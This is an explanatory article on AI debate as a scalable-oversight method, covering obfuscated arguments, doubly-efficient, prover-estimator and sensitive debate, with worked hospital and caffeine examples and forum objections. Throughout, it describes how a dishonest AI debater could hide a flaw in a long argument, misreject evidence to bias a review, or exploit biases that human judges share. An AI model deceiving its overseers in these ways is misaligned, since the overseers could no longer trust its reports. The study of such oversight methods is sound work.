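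Brown-Cohen and Irving also consider a more general method. Bob takes a problem and a random candidate solution. If the candidate works, he asks Alice for a solution that works, and if it fails, he asks for one that fails, so he already has an answer to whichever question he asks. But for this to resemble real debates, each problem and its opposite would have to come up about equally often, and the opposite of an easy problem can be very hard. For example, it is easy to find a route through a network that is shorter than some limit, but finding one that is longer than the limit and never visits the same point twice is NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast general method for it.

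A commenter on the post raised a simpler objection, that Alice could answer "I don't know" whenever Bob tests her. She might have made up the original number and know its factors, while a fresh copy would notice that it didn't know the factors of Bob's number and could behave differently. The reply acknowledged the difficulty. Repeated "I don't know" answers would count against Alice only if the test problems were about as hard for her as the ones in her argument, and there was no useful way to formalize that assumption. The reply also mentioned a different protocol with better properties, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later published prover-estimator debate.

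Another commenter hoped that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in special circumstances that people could learn to recognise. To hide a flaw like this, an author has to spread the suspicion over many leaves, which is easy with prime factors but may be hard elsewhere. According to the reply, weaker versions are common. If someone asks for the best hotel in a city, Alice can offer the best one she has found in an hour, knowing that a longer search would probably find a better one. But Bob can beat her by searching for longer, and the judge can see whether the answer changes when one side gets more time. With factoring, extra time gives Bob nothing to show the judge until he has found a factor.

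### Debaters who know everything

An honest debater can lose even when it knows every fact about the world. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a simplified game in which both debaters have this knowledge and take turns truthfully revealing one fact each. The judge draws the correct conclusion from each fact, without allowing for the debaters' motives in choosing it, and stops after N facts from each side. If the answer depends on at most N facts, the honest debater can reveal them all, and the judge reaches the correct answer. If it depends on even one more, the judge's verdict can be as wrong as possible.

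Three kinds of question work badly in this game. The first kind favours the honest debater's opponent. To defend a sound plan with 1,000 leaves, the honest debater has to reveal all 1,000, while the opponent can spend his turns on irrelevant facts.

In the second kind, the outcome is unstable. Suppose the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of statements are true. Any statement the judge hasn't seen could reverse the answer, so if each is equally likely to be true or false, she stays at 50% until she has seen them all. If she instead expects the remaining statements to be false, she is confident after every argument but changes her mind after the next one, so the last speaker wins.

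The third kind allows stalling. In the hospital example, the dishonest debater might reveal that the pharmacy stores its records in an obsolete format. This alarms the judge until the honest debater reveals that the new system can convert the records. The plan is no better or worse than before, but the honest debater has used up a turn. With enough such distractions, or with ones that take several turns to explain, the judge runs out of patience and goes with her first impression.

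Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the order in which the debaters speak greatly changes their scores, the debate's outcome probably does not reflect the truth.

Kovařík and Carey's game leaves out the feature that makes recursive debate efficient. Debaters can reveal individual facts, but they can't make a summary claim and invite the opponent to attack it. If they could, the defender of the sound hospital plan could claim that all 1,000 leaves are true and challenge the opponent to name a false one. Kovařík and Carey expect such claims to make debates shorter and favour the truth. The claims would remove the disadvantage in the first kind of question, as long as the opponent of a flawed plan knows which leaf to name.

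### Delegated questions

Iterated amplification has a similar problem, although it involves no debate. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of an AI answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new AI to give the combined answer directly and repeat the process with that AI. In a comment under the 2020 post, Barnes describes the equivalent of an obfuscated argument as a way of splitting the question that includes subquestions the AI doesn't know how to answer.

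For example, a person who wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime might ask whether it has factors in the lower half of the range and in the upper half. Copies of the AI keep splitting the range, and any copy asked about a narrow interval says it contains no factor. This is almost always right, but the combined answer, that RSA-2048 is prime, is wrong. Another person might ask for the result of a primality test and a proof that the test works, and would get the right answer. Barnes worries that people can't always tell a bad way to split a question from a good one without unpacking the whole tree.

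She gave this argument in two sentences and said a fuller post would follow, but a later reader couldn't find it. If she is right, obfuscation doesn't require a strategic author. The person who splits the question by intervals may be honest, and amplification has no Bob to point out that the answer is wrong.

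## Doubly-efficient debate, which writes out every step

In the factoring debate, Bob has to choose between claims that he can't check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues remove this difficulty in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The debate is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater.

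### The protocol and its theorem

The debaters and the judge first agree on a procedure, M, for answering the question. M is a list of instructions, which can be in ordinary language, and some of them may call for human judgement. The debate then has three moves:

1. Alice writes a transcript of M, one line per step, ending with her answer. Where M calls for human judgement, she writes what she predicts a person would say.
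2. Bob names one line, and the earlier lines that it depends on.
3. The judge reads those lines. Alice wins if the line Bob named follows correctly from the others, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

Alice can get a line wrong by departing from the instructions or by mispredicting a person's answer. In either case, the judge has to ask a person at most one question.

Suppose M takes T steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater can win with work proportional to T log T, and that the number of human judgements needed does not depend on T. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The log T factor comes from keeping track of a position in a long transcript, and is about 20 for a million steps. In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater's work could grow exponentially.

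To prove this, suppose the correct answer is no, but Alice's transcript ends in yes. Bob carries out M himself and compares his transcript with hers. Since they end differently, there must be a first line where they differ. The lines before it are the same in both, so Alice's version of that line can't follow correctly from them, and Bob wins by naming it. If the correct answer is yes, Alice copies out the true transcript, and Bob has no wrong line to name.

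An obfuscated argument needs claims whose truth neither debater knows. In doubly-efficient debate, every line must be a claim a person could judge, and the theorem assumes that both debaters can predict the judgement. Alice therefore can't write "RSA-2048 has no factor in the lower half of the range" as a single line. She would have to write out a division for each of more than 10³⁰⁰ candidates. The primality test, by contrast, is short enough for either debater to write out in full.

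*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a historical example of the kind of author this protocol should catch. Robert Moses, a New York official who never held elected office, drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who sponsored and passed these laws didn't realise how much power they were giving him. But the phrases were in the text, so a second lawyer as skilled as Moses could have pointed them out, and a legislator would then have had to study only those phrases.

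### Halving the computation without guessing

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version in which the debaters search for a mistake by repeatedly halving the computation. Alice describes the computation's state at its halfway point, including everything in memory. Bob says which half contains the mistake, and Alice then describes the state halfway through that half. They repeat this until one step is left, which the judge checks. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds.

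This closely resembles the factoring debate, where Bob also had to choose between two halves in every round, but now he can run either half of the computation himself and see whether it ends where Alice claims. He never has to guess, but he must be able to carry out the whole computation. The judge has more to read than in the first version because she also checks that each halfway state is valid.

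If Alice writes out every step, the judge reads very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a computation made of s logic gates, each with two inputs. The judge reads log₂ s bits to find the gate Bob named, then three more for its output and two inputs. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

### Why the judge can't do this alone

Computer scientists already had ways for a weak judge to check the work of a single powerful prover. The PCP theorem, for example, shows that a prover can write a proof in a form the judge can meaningfully test by reading three randomly chosen bits. But these methods need an exact mathematical description of the computation, so their main theorems fail when the computation can consult a source whose inner workings nobody can inspect, such as human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get around this by having two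 AI provers compete.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate relies on two equally able AIs, one of them truthful, and that this may not be realistic. The objection about equal ability only partly applies here, because the theorem allows the dishonest side to be far more powerful. Bob must still be able to carry out M and predict people's answers, and his training must make him report the mistakes he finds.

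Chen and colleagues study what a judge can establish with only one AI. One of their methods works when the conclusion is robust, meaning it would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. The judge can then rely on random spot-checks, though the protocol also has to verify that the AI asked the right questions and processed the answers correctly.

For a conjunctive argument like the hospital plan, someone has to check every answer, and Bob does this for the judge.

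### A literature review on caffeine

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher gives the AI a plan:

1. Search for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks.
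3. Combine the results with a random-effects model, a statistical method that allows the true effect to differ between studies.
4. Look for the sources of those differences.

This plan is the procedure M. Whether a study's flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgement, so checking the whole review might take hundreds of expert opinions. Alice carries out the plan and records everything relevant, including the passages that justify keeping or rejecting each study. Suppose she wants the review to favour caffeine, so she rejects an inconvenient trial for a flaw it doesn't have. Bob has read the trial too and points to the line where she rejected it, so the judge needs an expert opinion on only that study.

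The researcher could also ask Alice to come up with the plan. Alice then writes a plan, a step-by-step justification of it, and a record of carrying it out. The agreed procedure is now to check that each part of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then to execute the plan. Bob only has to find a line in Alice's plan that a person would reject, so he doesn't need to think of a better one.

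This comes close to reviewing an AI's plan in practice, but the theorem takes the plan and its justification as given. It doesn't guarantee that an honest Alice can find a good plan or justify one she reached by intuition.

### When people disagree

Experts may disagree about whether a study is flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model human judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. Alice now predicts a probability, such as a 3/4 chance that a person will call the study flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4. Otherwise, Bob wins.

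If Bob doesn't object, the review still needs a yes or no before it can continue. The debaters draw one at random, with the probability Alice gave. Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1, using separate copies of the AIs so that neither can adjust its number to the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole number part. For example, 0.62 and 0.55 make 1.17, which becomes 0.17. Since this is below Alice's 0.75, the transcript records the study as flawed. As long as one side picks its number at random, the other can't influence the result.

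This version has a new weakness, because many small errors in the probabilities can add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this error with a number K. If each probability is off by at most some amount, the probability that M answers yes changes by less than K times that amount.

They contrast asking for a survey's average answer with asking whether its number of yes answers is odd or even. A few wrong answers barely change the average, but a single one reverses the odd-or-even result. With 1,000 answers and a 0.1% chance of error in each, that result is wrong about 43% of the time.

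The honest debater's work is now proportional to K²T log T, and the number of human judgements grows with K². The judge saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T, and K is too large for the hospital plan. If each of the plan's 1,000 leaves goes from certainly true to 99.9% likely, the chance that they are all true falls to about 37%. K is therefore about 1,000, and K² is about a million, far more than the number of leaves. The simpler protocol can still settle the plan with one question, but only if people's answers are certain.

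Even when K is small, the constant number of judgements can be very large. Under the published formula with K = 1, the judge collects about 20 million answers on the disputed line and checks that they match Alice's prediction to within 1/600. A better analysis might reduce the number, but by the usual formula for opinion polls, estimating a share near 75% that precisely still takes about 260,000 answers. Even with 20 million answers, the honest side is guaranteed to win only 60% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of about 130 debates would reduce its chance of losing to about 1%.

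The proof is probably sound, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a slightly different version of it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Its assumptions are more doubtful. It assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question, and the researchers acknowledge that this may overestimate the debaters' ability.

The theorem also doesn't protect against mistakes that people make consistently. In slides about the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that debaters may exploit these mistakes. For example, if most experts would wrongly call a sound caffeine trial flawed, Alice can predict their answer and reject the trial, and Bob will lose if he objects. At best, the protocol reproduces the conclusion people would reach if they judged every step.

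### The cost of writing everything down

The protocol works only for arguments that the debaters can produce in full. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this limitation with an AI that proposes a large change to software. In a recursive debate, the reviewing AI might claim that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding AI traces the calculation, and the reviewer objects to a step that uses a library (code written by others). The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the user is running a different version of the library, and a person checks the version number.

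In doubly-efficient debate, the coding AI must document how and why every piece of the code works before the reviewer says anything, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice, because a recursive debate needs only the details relevant to one line of objection.

Writing out every step adds the most work when an AI has learned a shortcut that people can't follow. The AI might recognise the answer in a few steps, while a version that people could judge would be as long as all the text it was trained on. Limiting the work to T log T doesn't help in that case, because T is the number of steps in the long version.

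Such a version may exist but be far too long for a person to work through. Human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, and many computer scientists believe that any reasonable computer can simulate another with only a polynomial slowdown. This suggests that the version exists, but a polynomial slowdown can still be enormous. If n steps of the AI's reasoning became n¹⁰⁰ steps for a person, a ten-step shortcut would become 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

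The two-oracle model was an attempt to describe this gap. Prover-estimator debate is meant to protect Bob from obfuscated arguments without writing everything out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed obfuscated arguments as future work in their slides on doubly-efficient debate.

### Choosing a line in a finished text

For the hospital plan, Alice would have to write out all 1,110 statements before Bob chose one, whereas recursive debate needed only 30. Bob would check the 1,000 leaves, find that the pharmacy backup doesn't restore, and show the judge that one line. This works whether Alice is fallible or strategic, because Bob doesn't rely on her to tell him where to look.

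Bob can safely choose where to look here because the text is already complete and he can check every line. If Alice wrote the details only after hearing his choice, she could tailor them to it. And if nobody had tried to restore the backups, Bob would again have to guess which one would fail, even with the whole plan in front of him.

A human reviewer can meet the first condition by asking for the complete plan before she chooses what to open. This prevents the AI from inventing details to suit her questions, but she still won't know which leaf is false. If she has only an afternoon, she could divide the 1,000 leaves among ten colleagues who can check them, then look only at the lines they dispute.

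## Prover-estimator debate, which asks for probabilities

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out the whole plan and Bob has to be able to check every line of it. Prover-estimator debate drops both requirements. Alice writes out only the branch under discussion, as in recursive debate. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to say which one is false, and Alice then chooses which subclaim to expand.

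A strategic author can therefore choose a sound step to expand every time, but this helps her only if she finds a mistake in Bob's probabilities. Bob can avoid such mistakes without knowing where the flaw is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025. In July 2026 they issued a revision that corrects an error in the main theorem and changes one of the rules. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), describes the earlier version, and several researchers raised objections in the comments.

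### The rules

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice starts by answering the question, for example by saying that the hospital plan will work. Bob gives a probability that it will. A random draw then comes out as "yes" with the probability Bob gave, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer. After this, each round has five moves:

1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
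2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the subclaims, which means a probability for every combination of true and false. Ten subclaims have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities. A rule agreed in advance determines whether the claim above would be true in that case.
5. Alice picks one subclaim to expand. Bob's probability for it becomes the estimate in dispute in the next round.

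The draw in the fourth move tests whether Bob's estimates are consistent with each other. Suppose he gave the plan a 70% chance of working, but in his distribution all ten steps are true only 40% of the time. If Alice said 70% was too high, she gains 0.3 times the round's stake from Bob on average. If she said it was too low, she loses the same amount to him, and if she said it was about right, neither gains anything.

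At the leaf, a human judge's ruling replaces the random draw. Suppose Bob gave the statement a 90% chance and Alice said this was too low. If the judge rules that the statement is true, Alice gains 0.1 points. The evidence for the leaf comes from a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate, so she can't tailor the evidence to the branch she has chosen.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Suppose the hospital plan has exactly one false leaf and neither debater knows which. Bob is sure the plan will fail, so he gives it a 0% chance, and Alice gets nothing from the opening draw. She says 0% is too low and lists the ten steps. Bob assigns a 10% probability to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one step is false. In his distribution, the plan always fails, which matches his 0%, and each step has a 90% chance of being true.

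Alice opens the seventh step and says that 90% is too low. She lists the ten tasks beneath it. If the step is false, one of these tasks is false. Bob doesn't know which, so he gives a 90% chance to all ten being true and a 1% chance to each combination with one false task. This gives each task a 99% chance of being true. At the next level, he gives each leaf 99.9%.

The judge then reads one leaf. In 999 debates out of 1,000 it is true, and Alice gains 0.001 points. In the remaining debate it is false, and she loses 0.999 points. On average she gains 0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0. She would also average zero if she had called Bob's estimates too high. The earlier rounds add nothing on average, because Bob's estimates are consistent with each other.

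In recursive debate, Bob lost 999 times out of 1,000 when he guessed at the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, he still can't show the judge the flaw, but he doesn't have to. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare him to a programmer reviewing code that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The reviewer is fairly sure the code is full of bugs but can't say where, and the person who wrote it probably can't either.

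The revision changed which of Bob's probabilities the next round uses. In the 2025 version, Bob went through the subclaims in order, and the next round used a conditional probability, which depended on how the random draw had come out for the previous subclaims. If the first six steps came out true, one of the last four had to be false, so the seventh had a 75% chance of being true. If one of the first six came out false, the seventh was certain to be true. Under the revised rules, the next round starts from the marginal probability in both cases, which is the 90% chance that a step is true when nothing is known about the others.

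### How small errors add up

The protocol also has to reward Alice when she is right, even if Bob lies. Suppose a claim counts as true if more than half of 12 studies support it, and eight of them do. Alice says the claim is true, and Bob dishonestly gives it a 0% chance. If he then gives accurate probabilities for the studies, they imply the claim is true. This contradicts his 0% estimate, and Alice gains the round's full stake.

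Bob can avoid the contradiction by spreading his lie over the studies. For the majority to fail, at least two of the eight supporting studies have to be false. In his distribution, the error probabilities of those eight must add up to at least two, so he has to give at least one of them a 75% chance or less of being true. Alice knows that this study supports the claim, so she opens it and says Bob's estimate is too low. When the judge agrees with her, she gains at least 0.25 points for each point at stake. If the stake is now four times as large, Bob loses at least as much as he would have lost by contradicting himself.

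This split is ρ-stable with ρ = 4. A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims can change the probability of the claim above them by at most ρε. The definition uses marginal probabilities, so it covers the case where Bob makes subclaims false together in the most damaging combinations.

The number of studies has little effect on ρ. A two-thirds majority fails only if a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favour, are wrong, so Li and colleagues also get ρ = 4 for a large body of studies. The margin matters much more. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, a single wrong one overturns it. Bob can make exactly one of the 50 false at a time, each 2% of the time, so that the claim is always false, which gives ρ = 50.

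In a purely conjunctive argument with q subclaims, Bob can make each subclaim false with probability 1/q, so that exactly one is false in every combination. Errors of only 1/q in the subclaims then change the claim they support from certainly true to certainly false, so ρ = q. For each level of the hospital plan, ρ is 10.

The stakes have to grow by a factor of ρ at each level, because Bob can shrink his error by up to that factor. The leaf is worth one point, so the opening reward in a tree with d levels is 1/ρ^(d+1). With three levels, the stakes are as follows:

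| Stage of the debate | Stake for ρ = 4 | Stake for ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening draw | 1/256 | 1/10,000 |
| Ten steps of the plan | 1/64 | 1/1,000 |
| Tasks beneath one step | 1/16 | 1/100 |
| Leaves beneath one task | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| Judge's ruling | 1 | 1 |

Suppose Bob's estimate for a true claim is off by e, and his largest error on the subclaims is f. Stability means his distribution gets the claim wrong by at most ρf. At a stake of s, a truthful Alice therefore gets at least s(e − ρf) on average. She then opens the subclaim with the error f, where the stake is ρs. In the next round, she can recover whatever she missed because of f, up to sρf. These amounts cancel all the way down to the leaf, and Alice ends with an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.

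That minimum is the difference the protocol can guarantee between a truthful Alice and a lying one, who averages about zero. With three levels, it is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. The width of the tree doesn't affect it directly. If every claim rests on a two-thirds majority of 99 subclaims, the tree has 970,299 leaves, but the minimum is still 1/256.

For the hospital plan, where ρ = q = 10, the minimum is smaller than the 1 in 1,000 chance that a random path reaches the flaw. Bob can use the same probabilities against a sound plan as against a flawed one. With the sound plan, every leaf is true, so Alice gains 0.001 points in every debate. With the flawed plan, she gains the same amount except in the one debate in 1,000 that reaches the false leaf. The judge learns as much as she would by opening random leaves.

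Developers could set the stakes for ρ = 4 and hope that Alice finds sturdy arguments. But if the only good argument for the sound hospital plan is the conjunctive one, Bob can hold her to 0.001 points, which is about a quarter of the 0.0039 she should earn for a true answer and little more than a liar would earn.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two halves:

- **Completeness.** Suppose that, on nearly all questions, Alice can split every claim in a ρ-stable way and answer every subclaim correctly. Then she has a strategy that earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on those questions, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power.
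- **Soundness.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average across all questions to at most the share she answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a margin η. Bob can make η smaller by computing more.

For example, if ρ = 4, the tree has three levels, and Alice answers 80% of the questions correctly, then Bob can keep her average score to at most 0.8/256 + η, or about 0.0031 + η. She could earn at least 0.0039 by always telling the truth, so lying on a fifth of the questions lowers her score as long as η is below about 0.0008.

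Soundness doesn't depend on the argument being stable, or on Alice knowing the answers to her subclaims. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that the stability assumption is necessary for the protocol to be useful, but not for it to be safe. A developer can train AIs this way without knowing whether stable arguments exist for the questions at hand. If none exist and Bob is playing well, Alice's average score will be low, and the developer can see that.

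This guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get any particular question wrong. It also assumes that Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob then finds the best reply to it, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. Li and colleagues consider this technically much weaker than requiring honesty to be each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Their October 2026 protocol achieves the stronger condition. To approximate the Stackelberg condition, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she learns against an opponent who has adapted to her.

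The soundness proof works because Bob's probabilities don't have to be correct. In the hospital example, every step was either true or false, and he gave each one a probability of 90%. This worked because Alice couldn't tell the difference between a random draw from his distribution and the real answers. The proof shows that a suitable distribution exists for any strategy Alice might use.

To construct it, Bob starts by giving every combination of true and false the same probability. He then looks for a test, a small program that can consult Alice's strategy, that distinguishes his random draws from the true answers on average. If he finds one, he adjusts his probabilities to reduce the difference and looks again. He makes these adjustments by online gradient descent, and known results about this method limit how many he needs. Once no test shows a difference above some small threshold, Alice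 can gain only a small amount, because her way of picking branches and directions amounts to such a test.

Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment uses the true answers, and finding those can take exponential computation. The proof shows only that the adjustments would stop after a limited number, so a reasonably small Bob exists with all of them built in. It doesn't show that training would produce him. Guan and Hou set out to test whether it would, using language models, in *When Debate Fails*.

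"Reasonably small" also needs qualification. In one debate, this Bob consults Alice's strategy O(q·2^(3q)·n·d³/η²) times, where n is the length of the question and O leaves out constant factors. The 2^(3q) comes from working with all 2^q combinations of q subclaims and writing out a probability for each. The margin η must be below the reward it is meant to protect, which is 1/10,000 for the hospital plan. With q = 10 and d = 3, the formula comes to about 3 × 10¹⁹ × n, for a plan with only 1,000 leaves.

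A trained Bob might need far less, because this is only an upper bound, and the savings are meant for much larger trees. But since η must shrink with 1/ρ^(d+1), the bound grows with depth at least as fast as ρ^(2d), while the number of leaves grows as q^d. The bound can fall below the work of reading everything only if q is greater than ρ² and the tree is deep enough. A conjunctive argument never meets these conditions. With two-thirds majorities, meeting them takes at least 17 subclaims per level, which makes 2^(3q) alone larger than 10¹⁵.

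### True arguments that are too delicate

In the comments under the post, Barnes said the technical work had really impressed her but shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples she had published with Christiano in 2020. She also thought the paper's title, which describes the protocol as avoiding obfuscation, was a bit misleading.

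The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up for the physics debates were fairly conjunctive too, so prover-estimator debate would give them little reward. Barnes had always seen obfuscated arguments as a problem of completeness, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated.

Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, suspected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments, unlike Barnes, hadn't realised that the problem affected only completeness, and that they should see the new result as significant. He also asked Barnes whether she thought the proof that a small Bob exists was too weak to matter in practice. Irving agreed with Barnes's original comment, and the post acknowledges that the protocol doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

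Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked for an example of a claim that has no stable argument. Barnes replied that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly the judge gets evidence about which debater is dishonest. As she understood it, the definition of stability ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof whose steps all have to be correct.

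She was commenting on the 2025 version, which required errors to shrink from one level to the next. For example, if Bob gave each subclaim a 90% chance, he might have to give the main claim 95%. The revision allows errors to grow by any fixed factor ρ, but gives smaller rewards. Short conjunctive arguments can therefore work. If a person could directly judge both steps of the proof that RSA-2048 is composite, ρ would be 2 and Alice would earn at least 1/4 of a point. But for a long conjunctive argument, the reward is so small that Barnes's objection still holds.

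An honest author might be able to replace a delicate argument with a sturdier one. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that this is possible when there is enough independent evidence for each statement that people judge. The proof uses John von Neumann's method for building a reliable machine from unreliable parts, which has several parts do the same job and takes a majority vote. For the hospital, this could mean testing every backup three times and accepting it if at least two tests succeed.

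That proof used the 2025 definition of stability, and the method doesn't make a conjunction more stable under the revised one. Suppose a step of the plan needs ten backups to work, and each has three tests. Bob can choose a backup at random, then two of its tests at random, and make those two false. Each of the 30 tests is then false 1 time in 15, but the step always fails because the chosen backup does. With the tests as subclaims, ρ is 15, compared with 10 if Alice had split the step directly into the ten backups.

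Another problem is knowing whether the evidence is independent. Three tests of a backup may all rely on the same faulty script. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can reliably tell if they could all be wrong for the same reason. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that debate may fail on hard-to-supervise tasks because it has no good way of combining correlated evidence.

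Irving added to Barnes's reply, saying that Alice must also know the answers to her subclaims. Otherwise, she could make any argument stable by using a multilinear extension, which replaces a list of values with a formula that agrees with the list but also has values at a huge number of other points. Changing one entry in the list changes the formula's value at most of these points, so a few random checks would find even a single error. But the debaters couldn't work out the values they were supposed to be arguing about.

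Barnes saw some hope for the wider problem because obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. She thought it plausible that her 2020 method for building them fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. The honest debaters on physics questions may also have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thought it was easy to find claims that an AI knows but can't support with a compact, stable argument. Christiano's example is an AI that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations.

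Alternatively, researchers could look for a protocol that recognises when the debaters would quickly find a flaw if there was one. Debaters who know some mathematics might quickly spot a false lemma, for example, but not the false interval in the factoring debate. A judge who could tell these cases apart could trust some long, delicate arguments. Even then, an AI might know things that no argument people could understand would establish.

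Irving thought experiments since 2020 had been too small to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted future ones to use well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and to test whether the judges get the right answer very reliably. Researchers who only try to show an improvement over a baseline need many debates, so they can give each one only limited time and scrutiny.

Pfau suggested a test of how often stable arguments can be found. Debaters would argue about whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, and they could see the textbook's proof but the judge couldn't. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof. The honest debater would then have to argue that the textbook's approach is more natural, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

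### When the prover knows more than the estimator

A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. In the hospital example, she could open the false step, then the false task, then the false leaf, and say each time that Bob's estimate is too high. He gives the leaf a 99.9% chance of being true, the judge rules that it is false, and Alice gains 0.999 points. With the stakes set for ρ = 10, that is almost 10,000 times the guaranteed reward for telling the truth. Alice exposes the flaw in her own plan but still scores far more than if she had never claimed that the plan would work.

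Irving replied that the protocol is for debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. In the theorem, both draw on the same set of functions, so Bob could work out anything Alice knows about the flaw and would then give the false step a probability near zero. Irving thought Alice shouldn't be able to hide things if the two are similar and Bob can also see her thoughts or the context she is working from. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, Irving expected her to find arguments Bob can't defend against.

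Gurkenglas pointed out that this assumption didn't appear explicitly anywhere. Irving acknowledged that the paper discusses the debaters' relative computing resources at length but never uses the word "heuristic". He and his colleagues had worked with the assumption for so long that they failed to state it.

### When judges share a bias

Charlie Steiner raised a different problem in the same comments. Suppose people tend to believe claims that sound positive and doubt claims that sound negative. Alice writes the subclaims and picks which one to open, so she can lead the debate to a positive statement such as "The pharmacy backup is in excellent condition". If Bob knows that the backup doesn't work and gives the statement a 0% chance, he loses a full point when the judge accepts it. He could predict the judge's answer and give the statement 100%. But to stay consistent, he has to raise his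 estimates for the claims above it, and if Alice has worded all the leaves this way, he ends up agreeing that the plan will work.

Irving replied that systematically biased people could reach a bad answer even if they judged every leaf of the tree, so the problem doesn't come only from debate's shortcut. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), he notes that asking people often enough can overcome random noise in their answers. Asking again doesn't correct an error they all share.

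Irving thought that some protocols might withstand certain kinds of shared error, and he considered this a big issue that needs more work. He was particularly concerned about organisations that plan to use scalable oversight on safety research done by AIs, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

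## Sensitive debate, the protocol of October 2026

Prover-estimator debate gives Alice a reason to be right on most questions, but it guarantees nothing about any particular plan. In the July 2026 revision, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed the guarantee had to be an average one, though they hadn't proved it. Three of the revision's authors, Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen, had found and fixed the error in the original theorem. In October, they and Brown-Cohen published a new protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. It handles the same class of arguments, and its guarantee covers each question separately.

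The difference matters to the hospital because, even if training makes Alice right about 990 of the 1,000 plans she writes, the hospital can't tell whether its plan is one of the other ten. Under a worst-case guarantee, if this plan is flawed, enough debates about it will almost certainly expose the flaw.

The new protocol also changes what Bob has to learn. In prover-estimator debate, good probabilities depend on Alice's strategy, so Bob has to adapt to her during training. Li and colleagues aim for a dominant-strategy equilibrium, in which each debater does best by playing honestly whatever the other does. Bob's honest strategy is a fixed procedure that he can follow even against an Alice he hasn't trained with. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, but they report no experiments.

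### Alice answers everything and Bob draws lots

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "all must hold" or "a majority must hold", and on a limit ρ for how sensitive an argument may be. Alice says whether the top claim is true. Each round then has three moves:

1. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true or false. She loses if her answers don't imply the claim she is defending.
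2. Bob calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in her answers. She loses if the result is above ρ.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using odds from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

At the leaf, the judge gives a ruling, and Alice wins if it matches her answer.

Bob's choice doesn't depend on what he believes about the plan. Alice may know where the flaw is, but she has to answer before the draw and can't influence it. In prover-estimator debate, Alice could gain an advantage by choosing the branch herself if she knew more than Bob.

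People still have to check that each split is valid. If Alice's ten steps leave out retraining the pharmacy staff, all ten could be true and the plan could still fail, and no draw among the ten would reveal the omission. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify a split, and Alice loses if her split fails the check.

### How Bob sets the odds

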